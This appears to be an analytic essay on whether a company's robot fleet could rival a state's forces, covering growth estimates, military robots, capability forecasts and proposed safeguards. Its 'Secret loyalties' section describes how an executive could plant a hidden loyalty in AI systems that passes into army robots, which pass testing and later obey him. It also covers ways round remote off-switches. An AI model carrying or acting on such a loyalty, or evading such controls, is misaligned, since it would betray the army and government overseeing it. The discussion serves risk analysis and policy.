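A company in the first stage could produce far more robots, but it would still have to persuade at least as many people as before, and they could record what they saw on their phones. Robots begin to copy themselves only in the second stage. The third stage is much more speculative, and a company that had completed the second would hardly need it to challenge a government.

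The note estimates in two ways how quickly the robots in the second stage could double their numbers. The first compares the annual output of American manufacturing with the value of its buildings and machines. In 2022, manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (The note has "billion" instead of "trillion", evidently by mistake.) If all of that output were new capital, manufacturing could produce as much capital as it already has in about two years (5.4 ÷ 2.6). The calculation ignores human labour, which makes up roughly half the costs, but automated factories could run day and night. Davidson and Hadshar then suppose that better management by AI would make production two to four times faster, which reduces the estimated doubling time to about one year or less.

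The other method is to estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to earn its own price. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours and was twice as productive per hour would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so it would pay for a $100,000 robot in five months. But the robots would also have to build new factories, and building them quickly is expensive. Accounting for both lengthens the estimate to between one and two years. Removing the cost of human thinking from robot production lowers it to about a year.

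Neither estimate is very firm. The first method's factor for better AI management is a guess, and without it that method would give two years. The note says "about a year" in some places and "a few years" in another. For comparison, the most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years.

### Binder's calculation

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, uses better data. The analysis starts from input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and American military planners later used it to study how fast industry could mobilise for a war with the Soviet Union.

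Binder's argument is easiest to follow in an economy that makes only one kind of good, which serves as material, machine and robot. Let a be the amount of the good that the economy uses up to make one unit, including what it needs to replace worn-out machines. Let k be the amount it has to invest to be able to make one more unit each year. Then

growth = (1 − a) ÷ k

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a is 0.5 and k is 0.7. Half of what the economy makes is left over. Every 0.7 units of this surplus invested adds one unit to yearly output, so growth is 0.5 ÷ 0.7, or 71 per cent a year. If the economy invests the surplus continuously, output doubles in the natural logarithm of 2 divided by 0.714, or about 0.97 years.

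In a real economy, a factory that needs a robot can't use steel instead. Binder's tables cover 402 industries in 2017, and each needs its own mix of the others' products. Steelworks need electricity, power stations need turbines, and turbines need steel. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which all the industries in such a system can grow together. Binder replaces human workers with robots and chips, and finds that output could double roughly every year. In the fastest-growing mix, industries make machinery, materials, energy and factories, and very little for people to consume.

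The present economy grows far more slowly because it can't manufacture workers. A firm that built twice as many factories would have nobody to staff the additional ones. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what the economy makes, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out.

Binder assumes no new technology. This makes the estimate conservative in one respect, because production methods from 2017 suit human workers and would work poorly for robots. He finds that even a tenfold rise in the price of robots and chips would barely change the result, because they are a small part of what the economy has to produce.

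### Testing the assumptions

In the one-good example, the doubling time is sensitive to delays and to consumption. If new capital takes a year to build, the capital that starts work today comes from last year's surplus, which was smaller. The growth rate g must then satisfy g = 0.714 × e^(−g), which gives about 45 per cent.

| Case | Growth a year | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything reinvested, no delay | 71% | 0.97 years |
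| Half the surplus reinvested | 36% | 1.9 years |
| One-year construction delay | 45% | 1.5 years |
| Half reinvested and a one-year delay | 27% | 2.5 years |

Binder's full model gives similar results. Its simulated economy doubles in well under two years with construction delays, and in 20 months when only half of output is reinvested. Neither factor therefore slows growth enough to support the sceptic's case. Even doubling in two and a half years would be much faster than any large economy has grown.

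The argument depends much more on the assumption that AI can do all human thinking work. Binder wrote in August 2026 that AI was not close to this, and that his own attempts to automate his job had failed. He argues that once AI could do every remote job, it could also operate robots, as people already do from a distance. This is a good argument about control, since teleoperating a robot is a remote job.

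It is less convincing about hardware. Binder says that hardware is not the bottleneck, whereas Tesla's engineers say that the hand and the gears are among their hardest problems. Part of the disagreement is about which machines the economy needs. Binder's economy would rely heavily on robotic arms, self-driving excavators and cranes, and companies already build arms and excavators that last for years. But if many jobs need a humanoid hand, durability could matter a lot. A robot that lasted a month instead of the five years that Agility assumes for Digit would cost 60 times as much per year of work, and Binder tested only a tenfold increase.

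Some jobs might be impossible to automate. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers, because those freed from the other 19 tasks could do the remaining one. This argument works for a whole country, but a company trying to do without people would still need as many workers as it has now to produce 20 times as much.

Law is another obstacle. Binder expects regulation to slow automation but not stop it, because factories would move to whichever state allowed them and the other states would fall behind. That reasoning applies to the world as a whole, but a single company needs permits for its plants, mines and power lines from the governments it might one day defy, and it can't quickly move a factory to another state during a dispute.

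The starting stock is also tiny. IDC's count for 2025 and Counterpoint's for the first nine months of 2026 add up to some 56,000 humanoids. If that number doubled every year, it would take seven and a half years to reach 10 million. Binder still projects tens of millions of robots within a few years after such AI arrives. He expects investors to outbid everyone else for machine tools and construction workers, and perhaps to draw more people into factories for a time. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. The early years would therefore depend on ordinary firms and human workers.

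### Why a company differs from an economy

The growth rate of an automated economy is a poor guide to how fast one company could build a fleet. In peacetime a company can grow much faster than the economy around it, because it can buy what it doesn't make. Tesla raised its output of Optimus robots tenfold within months using human workers and ordinary suppliers, without needing robots to build them.

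The same company would soon stop growing if it were cut off from suppliers. Being able to make only some of the parts helps much less with manufacture than with repair, because a factory that makes 90 per cent of a robot's parts can't finish any more robots once it runs out of the rest. If the factory made everything except the chips and had 30,000 chips in storage, it could build only 30,000 more robots, at one chip each.

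To keep growing on its own, the company would need its own version of most of the heavy industry in Binder's tables, including mines, smelters, power stations and chip plants, but not the industries that serve consumers. These sites would cover a great deal of land, probably in several countries, and would be connected by roads and power lines that the police could block. The company would have far more to defend than a company with one factory, though an attack on any single site would do it less harm.

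Growth would also help a company rival its government only if it were faster than other firms' growth. If every firm's automated factories doubled each year, a company with 1 per cent of them would still have 1 per cent three years later, and its government could call on the rest. Binder points out that a two-year head start gives four times the production, but he is writing about rival countries. A company would first have to get that far ahead of every competitor in its own country and stay there.

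The calculation matters if one company owns most of a country's automated industry, as in Forethought's scenario about a break-up order. Its suppliers would then be its own subsidiaries, and the government would have few competitors to turn to. The company would also grow during any legal challenge. If its output doubled every year, it would produce eight times as much at the end of a three-year antitrust case as at the start.

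## How states' own robots and rules change the comparison

A company that doubled its output every year would still face a government that can buy robots too. The thresholds describe what a fleet can do, but whether it rivals the state depends on what the police and the army can do against it. If they get the same machines, a company could cross every threshold and be no closer to defying a court than it is today. This objection has four premises:

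1. A state can buy or build robots as good as the company's, and about as soon.
2. It can arm them lawfully, which the company can't.
3. It adds them to the forces it already has.
4. The robots it buys will obey it.

If all four hold, better robots help the state at least as much as the company.

### Ground robots in Ukraine

Ukraine ordered over 22,000 ground robots between January and July 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *US Military Invests $115 Million in Ground Robots*, about as many machines as all the world's humanoid makers shipped in the first half of the year. Most are low vehicles on wheels or tracks, which are good at carrying loads across muddy fields under fire but would be of little use for searching an office. Farrell (2026), in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*, reports over 30,000 missions in October, or about 1,000 a day, compared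 with 7,511 in all of January. These missions include supply runs and evacuations.

Some of the robots fight, and one held a front-line position for 45 days, according to Euromaidan Press' *Frontline report* (2026). The soldiers' saying that a drone cannot hold ground therefore does not apply to every unmanned machine. On 13 April the president's office announced that Ukrainian forces had captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots, without losing anyone. UNITED24 Media describes footage of unmanned systems clearing a position near Kupiansk.

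A much larger attack failed in November. Russian Telegram channels reported that 28 armed ground robots had advanced on positions near Lyman and that Russian troops had repelled them. Two robots carried automatic grenade launchers, 18 carried two anti-tank launchers each, and eight carried explosives to detonate on arrival, according to Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*. In *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, Axe (2026) credits Russian drones with the win but doesn't expect it to matter much, because Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands.

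Russia also uses ground robots and loses many of them. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 in 2026, but Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, notes that the Ukrainian General Staff's tally since 2022 is only 3,213. The two figures must measure different things, and the higher one may include damaged robots that Russia recovered.

People still run these machines. Lieutenant Volodymyr Dehtyarov of the National Guard's Khartiia Corps, quoted in the Deccan Herald, says everything always depends on how well the commander, staff and operators are trained. He sees new tactics in the robot assaults but no fundamentally new technology.

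An army can staff remotely operated robots more easily than a company can. If 22,000 robots each needed a crew of two, Ukraine would have to find 44,000 soldiers, who already take orders and serve lawfully. A company planning to defy the state would have to recruit that many people willing to join it. A state can therefore get military value from robots long before they work without remote operators, while a company has to wait for ones that need fewer.

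### Humanoids on trial

Humanoids are at a much earlier stage, and no army appears to have them in regular service. The US start-up Foundation has a $24 million Pentagon contract to develop humanoid soldiers, according to Tangermann (2026), in *These Robot Soldiers Are Getting Downright Terrifying*. Open Magazine's *Are Humanoid Robots the Future of Warfare or Just Expensive Science Fiction?* reports that Foundation has tried out its robot, Phantom, with the US military and in Ukraine, but that experts doubt such robots are ready for battle. In October the US Army held a competition to explore military uses for humanoids. Terrill (2026), in *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots*, describes the field as still far from mass-producing humanoid soldiers.

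Foundation's chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, was more hopeful in a late 2025 interview with Koetsier (*Terminator?*). Phantom is 1.75 metres tall and weighs 80 kilograms, and one proposed use is to send it into a building ahead of soldiers. At the time, two Phantoms were working in a car plant, plugged into the mains. Pathak hoped to build 10,000 in 2026, including about 1,200 by the end of June. Smart Analytics Global's estimate for those six months leaves fewer than 600 humanoids for all makers outside China combined, so Foundation was probably well behind its plan.

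China Military Online's *Unmanned Equipment Deployed in Combat Training* (2026) shows China's army training with robot dogs and drones. Its humanoid robots are prototypes. In early December state television showed an adult-sized one in a helmet and body armour, crouching, crawling and working with three four-legged "robot wolves" at a weapons test site. Developers have built versions for engineering, reconnaissance and defence against chemical, biological and nuclear hazards. According to a Korean news report, *포복하고 늑대로봇과 협업...中, 휴머노이드 병사 공개* (박, 2026), nobody has disclosed whether any combat unit has the humanoids.

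Chinese military researchers have gone further in their open planning. Their scenarios include humanoids in an urban assault force and behind enemy lines, according to The Star's *From dance floor to war* (2026). To seize a ministry, a corporate fleet would need the skills these operations require.

The Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command is also still a plan. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced it on 30 September 2026 to bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November set a target for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Congress must authorise a new command of this kind, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has if Congress doesn't act.

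The Pentagon's spending on ground robots is small so far. It committed just over $115 million to them in 2026, which would buy 2,500 humanoids at the average 2025 price. It could easily afford more, since the example fleet would cost $4.6 billion, less than 1 per cent of annual US defence spending. The premise is right that a large, rich state can get the same machines, but wrong that it can get them about as soon.

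### Lawful weapons and existing forces

A state has the advantage of being allowed to arm its robots, while a company that mounted machine guns on its humanoids would give the police a reason to raid it. Even unarmed robots would help the state against a company that was resisting enforcement. Officers facing several thousand humanoids in a corridor could send in tracked machines to drag them out, without risking injury. But the officers who escort bailiffs have no such machines. The robots in Ukraine belong to the army and the National Guard.

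States may also limit their own use of armed robots. Forethought tentatively suggests banning fully autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, to make it harder for a president or general to use them in a coup. Only human soldiers would deal with a human uprising. The proposal makes an exception for AI systems inside the country, so the state could still use autonomous weapons against a company's robots. But the company could exploit the rule by placing a few hundred loyal employees among its robots, which would force the state to send soldiers.

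Existing forces matter most in sustained fighting, where an army can add artillery, aircraft and intelligence to whatever robots it has, and less on the night of a coup. Twenty thousand army robots in a depot across the country won't reach government ministries by dawn, and the ones nearby are useful only if someone orders them to intervene. A colonel who is waiting to see which side wins would not give that order.

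### When the company supplies the army

The fourth premise, that the state's robots will obey it, is the weakest. Few governments make their own robots, so an army would have to get them from the kind of company it might one day confront. Foundation rents out its robots instead of selling them, and Pathak expected to need many more technicians to maintain them. If an army rented robots on those terms, the supplier could withhold repairs, spare parts or new software during a dispute. Ukraine had a similar problem when its Starshield drones lost speed and nobody would admit to limiting them.

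Suppliers can also influence what an army buys. When Hegseth announced the new command, he also launched Project Meridian, a 120-day study of future warfare. Musk leads it with Palmer Luckey, the founder of the arms maker Anduril, and the former politician Newt Gingrich, according to Bot Mutiny's *Hegseth's Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Intercept. Musk, who heads the American company with the largest plans for humanoids, is therefore helping to advise the armed forces on what they will need, though this does not mean the Pentagon will buy the company's Optimus robots.

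Armies already depend on the makers of their fighter jets, but a jet can fly for a while without its maker's help, and the pilot decides where it goes. An autonomous robot's supplier trains the model that makes those decisions. Buying from many firms reduces the danger of depending on one supplier, as Ukraine already does. Euromaidan Press counts more than 40 models of ground robot, so no single maker could easily stop them all.

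### Secret loyalties

A supplier that withheld spare parts would soon give itself away. Forethought worries about a supplier that keeps delivering. It says an AI system has a secret loyalty if it appears to serve an institution while working for someone outside the chain of command, as a spy does. This goes beyond a hidden trigger that makes a system misbehave on a few rare inputs. A secretly loyal robot would pursue its real master's interests flexibly, including in situations nobody had planned for. In Forethought's account, an executive could bring this about as follows:

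1. He replaces the company's researchers with AI systems that openly obey him.
2. He tells them to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation.
3. Each generation passes the loyalty on to the systems it designs.
4. Defence contractors use the company's AI to design military robots, because nobody else's is as good.
5. The robots pass the army's tests and behave normally until he orders them to act.

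Before the army starts testing its robots, the AI that designed them may already have done a lot of work to help them pass.

An executive could gain more by secretly controlling the army's robots than by building a fleet. Suppose the army has 20,000 autonomous robots. To match them, the company would have to build 20,000 equally good ones. But it would need to control only 10,000 of the army's, because every robot it gained would be one the army lost. The army would also have paid for them, armed them and perhaps stationed them at the defence ministry. Unlike corporate humanoids, the army's robots might well convince the colonel that part of the army had joined the coup.

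Getting that far undetected would be hard. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that AI systems could so far learn to deceive only in crude ways that were easy to discover, and that hiding a loyalty in a prominent system would take too much technical work to go unnoticed. AI now does more of that work, so fewer people might see it happen. In an auditing experiment that Forethought cites, teams with access to a model's training data found its hidden objective, but a team that could only question the model did not. An army would therefore need to see its supplier's training data, which companies guard closely.

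Nobody could take over Ukraine's current ground robots through a secret loyalty alone, because people steer them. The danger grows as armies let robots act on their own. A state that rushed to automate its forces in response to a corporate fleet would therefore be better protected from the fleet but more exposed to the company that trained its robots.

### Rules for factories, suppliers and off-switches

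Forethought proposes preliminary rules for this. The one most relevant to a robot maker is to judge machinery by what it could produce, whatever its owner says it is for. If an automated factory for drones and general-purpose robots could quickly and discreetly switch to making weapons, it should have oversight to prevent that. So should the robots themselves, if someone could quickly turn them into a force capable of a coup.

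Almost any electronics plant could make some kind of drone, so the rule might cover thousands of harmless factories, though the words "quickly and discreetly" narrow it a good deal. A plant with 5,000 workers can't change its product without the workers noticing, so regulators could concentrate on plants that need very few people. They could also set a minimum size, perhaps the mass-manufacture threshold of 60,000 robots a month, but a plant a tenth that size could still worry a small country.

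Inspectors would have to visit often. If they come at random, once every 90 days on average, the company has a 72 per cent chance of finishing a 30-day conversion before anyone arrives. With a visit every 10 days on average, the chance falls to 5 per cent. Nobody has published a good estimate of how long a conversion would take, so the required frequency of visits is unknown.

Forethought also wants armies to buy autonomous systems from several suppliers, so that one disloyal supplier couldn't carry out a coup. The suppliers would also have to use AI from different developers, because five robot makers offer little protection if one company's model controls all their robots. Within the army, either many officers would each command a small group of robots, or a large group would act only when several people had approved the order.

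The last safeguard is a remote off-switch under human control, hard-coded so that it doesn't depend on a neural network behaving as intended. Forethought proposes this for autonomous weapons, but a government could also require it in civilian fleets. It would work badly on a fleet that had crossed the jamming threshold, because robots that can operate without a communications link can keep operating when the stop signal doesn't reach them.

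Permissions that expire would let a state halt a corporate fleet by jamming it. Each robot would stop unless it had received a signed message from a regulator within, say, the past two hours. The interval would have to be short, because robots with a fresh 24-hour permission could seize a ministry and hold it for a day. But the shorter the interval, the more often ordinary network failures would stop robots in hospitals and warehouses. An attacker could also steal the signing key to keep a rogue fleet running, or block the messages to stop a lawful one. A company that makes its own robots could leave the mechanism out of some of them, so inspectors would have to take robots apart to check.

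### What existing rules cover

Existing rules cover only parts of this. American makers of military weapons have to register with the State Department, and makers of explosives need a federal licence. These duties start only when a company begins making such products, which may be too late if it converts quickly. The European Union's AI Act classifies systems as high-risk largely by their intended purpose, an approach Forethought warns against for machinery, and it excludes systems used only for military purposes. European machinery law requires an emergency stop on most machines, but the stop is meant for workers beside the machine, so it won't help police who need to shut down a fleet from outside the building.

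California now partly regulates powerful models that companies keep to themselves. When Forethought published its report, companies had no duty to disclose what such models could do. A law signed in September 2025 requires the largest AI developers to assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally and to send summaries to the state, and it protects employees who report dangers. But it applies only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The six-day training run for CogACT2 used less than a thousandth of that, so a company that made only robots and their control models could easily fall outside the law.

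In 2022 six robotics companies, including Boston Dynamics, Agility and Unitree, pledged not to weaponise their general-purpose robots. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models forbids them to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. Both commitments are useful, but they bind only the companies that made them, and an owner planning a coup would ignore the pledge and train a model without the constitution.

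Neither the United States nor the EU seems to have a general system for inspecting robot factories based on what they could make. International inspectors already visit commercial chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, including some that have never made anything on the treaty's lists of dangerous substances, because a plant that makes pesticides may be able to make nerve agents. To do the same for robots, governments would need to agree on which plants to inspect, and the companies would object to showing inspectors their production lines.

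### How long a company could stay ahead

A company can order robots as soon as its chief executive decides to, while Hegseth's command has a year to begin operating and may need a new law. Governments move faster in wartime. Ukraine's "Lava" unit started as an unmanned systems battalion in September 2025 and had become a regiment by April 2026, according to UNITED24 Media. Other governments could probably also move much faster than the Pentagon does in peacetime, but only once they felt threatened.

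The company might also keep its best models to itself. Forethought notes that AI companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. Davidson gives a 40 per cent chance that software will advance as much in the first four months after AI research is fully automated as it would in about three years at the recent pace. In that case, an army whose models were four months old could be three years behind. Robots may gain less than chatbots, since they also need data from the physical world and durable hands, but a company could send a better model to its whole fleet overnight.

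A simple calculation shows how much delay matters. Suppose the state's existing forces are worth a million robots (F). The company has 100,000 and doubles its fleet every year, and the state buys as many as the company has, but L years later. If C(t) is the size of the company's fleet after t years, then

company's strength ÷ state's strength = C(t) ÷ (F + C(t − L))

| State's delay | Now | After 3 years | After 5 years | If growth never stopped |
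| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9% | 44% | 76% | Approaches 100% |
| 6 months | 9% | 51% | 98% | Approaches 141% |
| 2 years | 10% | 67% | 178% | Approaches 400% |

Without a delay, the company never catches up, so the objection holds. A two-year delay lets the company overtake the state in under four years, because the state's large initial advantage in soldiers and tanks matters less as both fleets grow.

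The calculation leaves out the state's best option, which is to stop the fleet from growing. A government doesn't need to match the size of a private fleet if it can close the factory, cut off the electricity or requisition other makers' robots. A company would be ahead only if its lead lasted longer than the government took to notice, decide and get a court or an army to act. Slow courts would help the company, as they do in Forethought's break-up scenario, but it would still have to double its fleet five times without alarming anyone.

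Small states have far fewer ways to resist a corporate fleet. Costa Rica has no army, and the example fleet would far outnumber its police. Its government could still cut off the power or freeze the company's accounts. If that failed, it would have to hope that a stronger country sent troops, as France did for President M'Ba.

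## When each threshold might be crossed

A government's ability to prepare for a corporate fleet depends partly on how much warning it gets. Research firms and banks publish many forecasts of robot sales, because manufacturers and investors want them. Far fewer people have forecast what the robots will be able to do, and hardly anyone has estimated when they will be able to do repairs or work under jamming.

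### Mass manufacture

Smart Analytics Global, which sells market reports on robots, expects makers to ship about 60,000 humanoids in 2026 and 500,000 a year by 2030, according to TechNode. That implies growth of about 70 per cent a year. The firm counted nearly four times as many shipments in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier, so it expects growth to slow sharply. It gave some reasons in an April press release, *Humanoid and Quadruped Robot Shipments to Grow 73% CAGR Through 2030*. Growth had been "largely supply-driven", and demand from buyers who only wanted to explore or test robots was nearing a ceiling. The firm also expected makers that had expanded ahead of proven demand to face growing pressure to consolidate from 2027.

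IDC forecasts more than 510,000 humanoids a year by 2030 in *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026). Morgan Stanley expects 446,000 from China alone, according to Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again* (2026). Bank of America forecasts 1.2 million, which Fortune (2026) attributes to falling costs. The bank expects the parts of a Chinese humanoid to cost less than $17,000 by 2030, down from $35,000 in 2025. Omdia expects shipments to pass a million a year by the early 2030s, as Chan reports, and to reach 2.6 million a year in 2035, according to Gizmochina's *Chinese robot company AGIBOT took 39% of the global humanoid market* (2026).

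None of these firms forecasts when one company might reach the threshold of building 60,000 working robots a month, or 720,000 a year. That is more than Smart Analytics Global or IDC expects the whole world to ship in 2030. By Smart Analytics Global's count, AgiBot, the largest maker, shipped about 1,400 a month in the first half of 2026 and had 44 per cent of the market. If the largest maker kept that share, it would reach 60,000 a month once world shipments passed about 1.64 million a year. The last column of the table shows when that would happen if each forecast's growth rate continued.

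| Forecaster | Made in | Humanoids shipped a year | Growth a year | Largest maker reaches 60,000 a month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank of America | March 2026 | 90,000 in 2026; 1.2 million in 2030 | About 90% | 2031 |
| IDC | April 2026 | 510,000 in 2030 | Nearly 95% | 2032 |
| Morgan Stanley (China only) | June 2026 | 50,000 in 2026; 446,000 in 2030 | 73% | 2033 |
| Smart Analytics Global | Mid-2026 | 60,000 in 2026; 500,000 in 2030 | 70% | 2033 |
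| Omdia | January 2026 | 13,000 in 2025; 2.6 million in 2035 | 70% | 2035 |

If shipments instead kept growing nearly fourfold a year, the largest maker would get there in 2029.

Company targets are earlier still. Tesla's planned line would build about 83,000 Optimus robots a month at its full rate, and in October 2026 Musk thought reaching that rate would take a year or longer. *Chinese carmaker Xpeng to begin mass production of humanoid robot in 2027* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Xpeng plans to start mass-producing its humanoid, Iron, in January 2027 and to sell tens of thousands that year. Xpeng's line can assemble a robot every 150 seconds, or about 17,500 a month if it runs day and night, which is less than a third of the threshold. Both companies have an interest in sounding confident, since they are raising money or selling shares based on these plans.

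A company building its own fleet could build robots faster than the sales forecasts suggest if it had enough money. In early December 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a website where volunteers estimate the chances of future events, gave an 80 per cent chance that some organisation or state would launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031. Only 31 people had answered the question.

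Long-range estimates for humanoid robots run from about 1 million to 75 million. Smart Analytics Global's growth rate implies about 1.1 million shipped from 2026 to 2030. In October 2025, the 23 forecasters who answered Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) expected 3.47 million sold before 2031 for household work alone. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* extends recent production trends to 2031 and projects about 75 million humanoids worldwide, though the research group calls this much more speculative than its projections for other robots.

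Even an accurate sales forecast can be badly wrong about what the robots do. Counterpoint Research predicted that more than 100,000 humanoids would be installed worldwide by 2027, and makers are roughly on course for that. It also predicted that 72 per cent of the robots installed in 2027 would go to logistics, manufacturing and carmaking. But by its own count, only 18 per cent went to factories and logistics in the first half of 2026, and most of the others went to performers, researchers and data collectors.

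### Dexterity

In his first set of dated predictions, published in January 2018, Brooks said that dexterous robot hands would become generally available no earlier than 2030 and, he hoped, by 2040. He also predicted that a robot able to get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter, would arrive no earlier than 2030 in an expensive version and no earlier than 2035 in an affordable one. A robot searching a ministry would need both this mobility and dexterous hands.

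He relies on judgement based on long experience. One of the companies he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. He also has a commercial interest, since his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for some jobs.

In mid-2026 Brooks scored several of his predictions early. He had said that nobody would deploy two kinds of robot before 2028, one to help elderly people wash, use the toilet and get out of bed, and another to carry parcels from a van to inside the front door. He counted both predictions as correct, arguing that more than eight of the ten years had passed without visible progress.

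This is a good record, but the format makes it look better than it is. A prediction that something will not happen before 2028 can fail only if it happens early, so a forecaster who always names late dates will rarely be wrong. Brooks seems aware of this. He says he was far too optimistic in 2018 about funding for elder care research, and he thinks his 2030 and 2035 dates for home robots may be too early, because nobody has yet demonstrated, even in a laboratory, a robot that can cope with a real home.

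Brooks (2026) makes a newer, harsher prediction in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, but it is harder to score. He predicts that the dexterity of robots that companies can deploy will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. A robot could fit that description and still cross the threshold by doing 95 of 100 household and workshop tasks at half a person's speed.

Understanding AI, which interviewed many roboticists, expects humanoids to take "many years — maybe even decades" to overcome all their problems, including dexterity, cost, safety and durability. The newsletter quotes a rule of thumb from Brooks, who has rarely seen a robot technology go from laboratory demonstration to deployment in less than ten years. Generalist and Skild AI showed robots learning from a single demonstration in the summer of 2026, so by this rule the technology is unlikely to be deployed before 2036.

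Robots have improved faster than that at rehearsed jobs. In February 2026, *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) rated package sorting on a conveyor belt as validated only in the laboratory. The best evidence was a one-hour video in which a Figure robot worked about four times slower than an average employee. Three months later, Figure livestreamed its robots sorting packages for 200 hours.

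At the other extreme, Rivière and Denain rate assembling IKEA furniture that the robot has never seen as "early research stage". In the nearest demonstration, a robot at Berkeley positioned one kind of plank while a person drove all the screws. Assembling unfamiliar furniture is much closer to what the threshold requires, because the job is long, uses tools and involves unfamiliar parts.

Forecasters on Metaculus have put dates on several demanding jobs, most of them in the early 2030s:

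| What robots will do | Median date | Forecasters | Estimate from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Build a personal computer unaided | August 2030 | 19 | Mid-2026 |
| Do household work generally and reliably | August 2032 | 53 | Late 2025 |
| Build a small house unaided | August 2032 | 16 | December 2026 |
| Change a baby's nappy safely and reliably | July 2041 | 18 | Late 2025 |

The computer estimate comes from Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer*, and the household and nappy estimates come from Metaculus' *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024). Metaculus also gives a range of April 2029 to June 2038 for the household robot. Another prediction market, *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed*, put the chance of such a robot before 2030 at 49 per cent in December 2025. These forecasters aren't selling robots,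 but they are few and may have read the same news.

Robots are forecast to build houses nine years before they change nappies, probably because mistakes are more dangerous when handling a baby than a brick. Makers have to prove that a household robot is safe before they sell it, but a company planning to seize a ministry would care much less about safety and could use a robot as soon as it worked. The dates for household products may therefore be too late for estimating when corporate fleets could rival state force.

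Forecasts have also changed quickly. In autumn 2025, forecasters gave a 45 per cent chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn tasks from video would be on sale for under $20,000 before 2030. By July 2026, the probability on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot* was 74 per cent. Some humanoids already meet the price condition.

People in the industry disagree about the timing. Brian Gu, Xpeng's co-president, expects the company's Iron robot to enter homes within one to two years. But in August the chief executive of a company known for its backflipping robots said that robots were still years from a "ChatGPT moment", according to Fortune's *Home robots*. His company's shares had just risen 460 per cent, so he was speaking against his own interest, which makes his view more credible than Gu's.

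Robots should be ready for warehouses sooner than for homes. Nathan Metzger, a professional forecaster quoted in Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, thinks several companies will almost inevitably be selling competent general-purpose warehouse robots before 2030. His colleague Ľuboš Saloky stresses that humanoids are still slow, expensive and experimental. Metzger could easily be right without anyone having crossed the threshold, because a warehouse owner can prepare the building for the robots.

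### Work without remote operators and under jamming

Nobody seems to have forecast when one person will be able to look after 2,000 robots. Brooks's closest prediction is that driverless taxis will not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. He originally meant taxis that needed no remote help, but he now also counts Waymo's, which do need it, and still expects to be right.

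Waymo had 70 agents on duty in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars. With the same number of agents, each would have covered 64 cars in late November. If that ratio kept rising at the same pace, it would reach 2,000 cars per agent in about 2033. If Waymo met its goal of 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 without adding agents, and the ratio then kept rising at that faster pace, it would reach 2,000 in 2029. Both dates are rough, and they are too early if Waymo has hired more agents since February, as it may well have.

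These dates are for cars, which drive on mapped roads and mostly avoid contact. Humanoids are much further behind, since many still need one operator per robot. Their makers could catch up quickly if the models that learn from one demonstration also learn to recover from their own mistakes, but humanoids in unfamiliar buildings are unlikely to need less help than robotaxis do.

For jamming, even indirect forecasts are scarce. Respondents to Rivière's Metaculus questions gave a 25 per cent chance that Russia or Ukraine would deploy a million ground robots in a single year before 2031, and a 50 per cent chance that some country's armed forces would send at least 5,000 four-legged robots to a war zone by then. Both questions are about numbers of robots, and an army could reach either number with robots that people steer by radio.

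Military programme dates are no more informative. The Pentagon aims for its Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating on 1 October 2027, but the command could do so without any robots that work under jamming. Ukraine's experience is better evidence of how fast armies can adopt automation. Automatic guidance went from a small fraction of Ukraine's drones to widespread use in about two years, but it covers only the last minutes of a flight.

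It is easier to say which threshold is likely to come first than when each will be crossed. A company is unlikely to cross the jamming threshold before it can manage with very few operators, because a fleet that works for three days with every outside link cut also works for three days without remote operators. How long the jamming threshold takes after that depends on where the models controlling the robots run. A company that replaces its operators with better models on the robots themselves will already have done most of the work needed to cross it. If the company uses a large model in a data centre instead, its robots could be no better at working without outside links than before.

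### Repair and self-copying industry

Robots already recharge themselves at sites their owners have equipped for it. They could begin replacing modules around 2030 if the forecast for building computers is right, since both jobs mostly involve fitting standard parts together. But replacing a humanoid's leg may be harder than installing a graphics card, because the leg is much heavier and may be bent.

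Engineering targets give little indication of when the harder thresholds might be crossed. Agility assumes that each Digit will last five years, but that figure is part of a rental price calculation. Musk's date of late 2027 for large-scale production of Optimus presumably requires a robot that lasts longer than a month, but he has given no date for a robot that can repair another.

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate about when AI could keep itself running and growing if every human died. This is the nearest thing to a forecast of full upkeep, though it is much harder to achieve. AI would have to run mines, power stations, chip plants and robot factories, so it is close to the test for self-copying industry. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the evaluation group METR, thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, who writes for Understanding AI, gives it less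 than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

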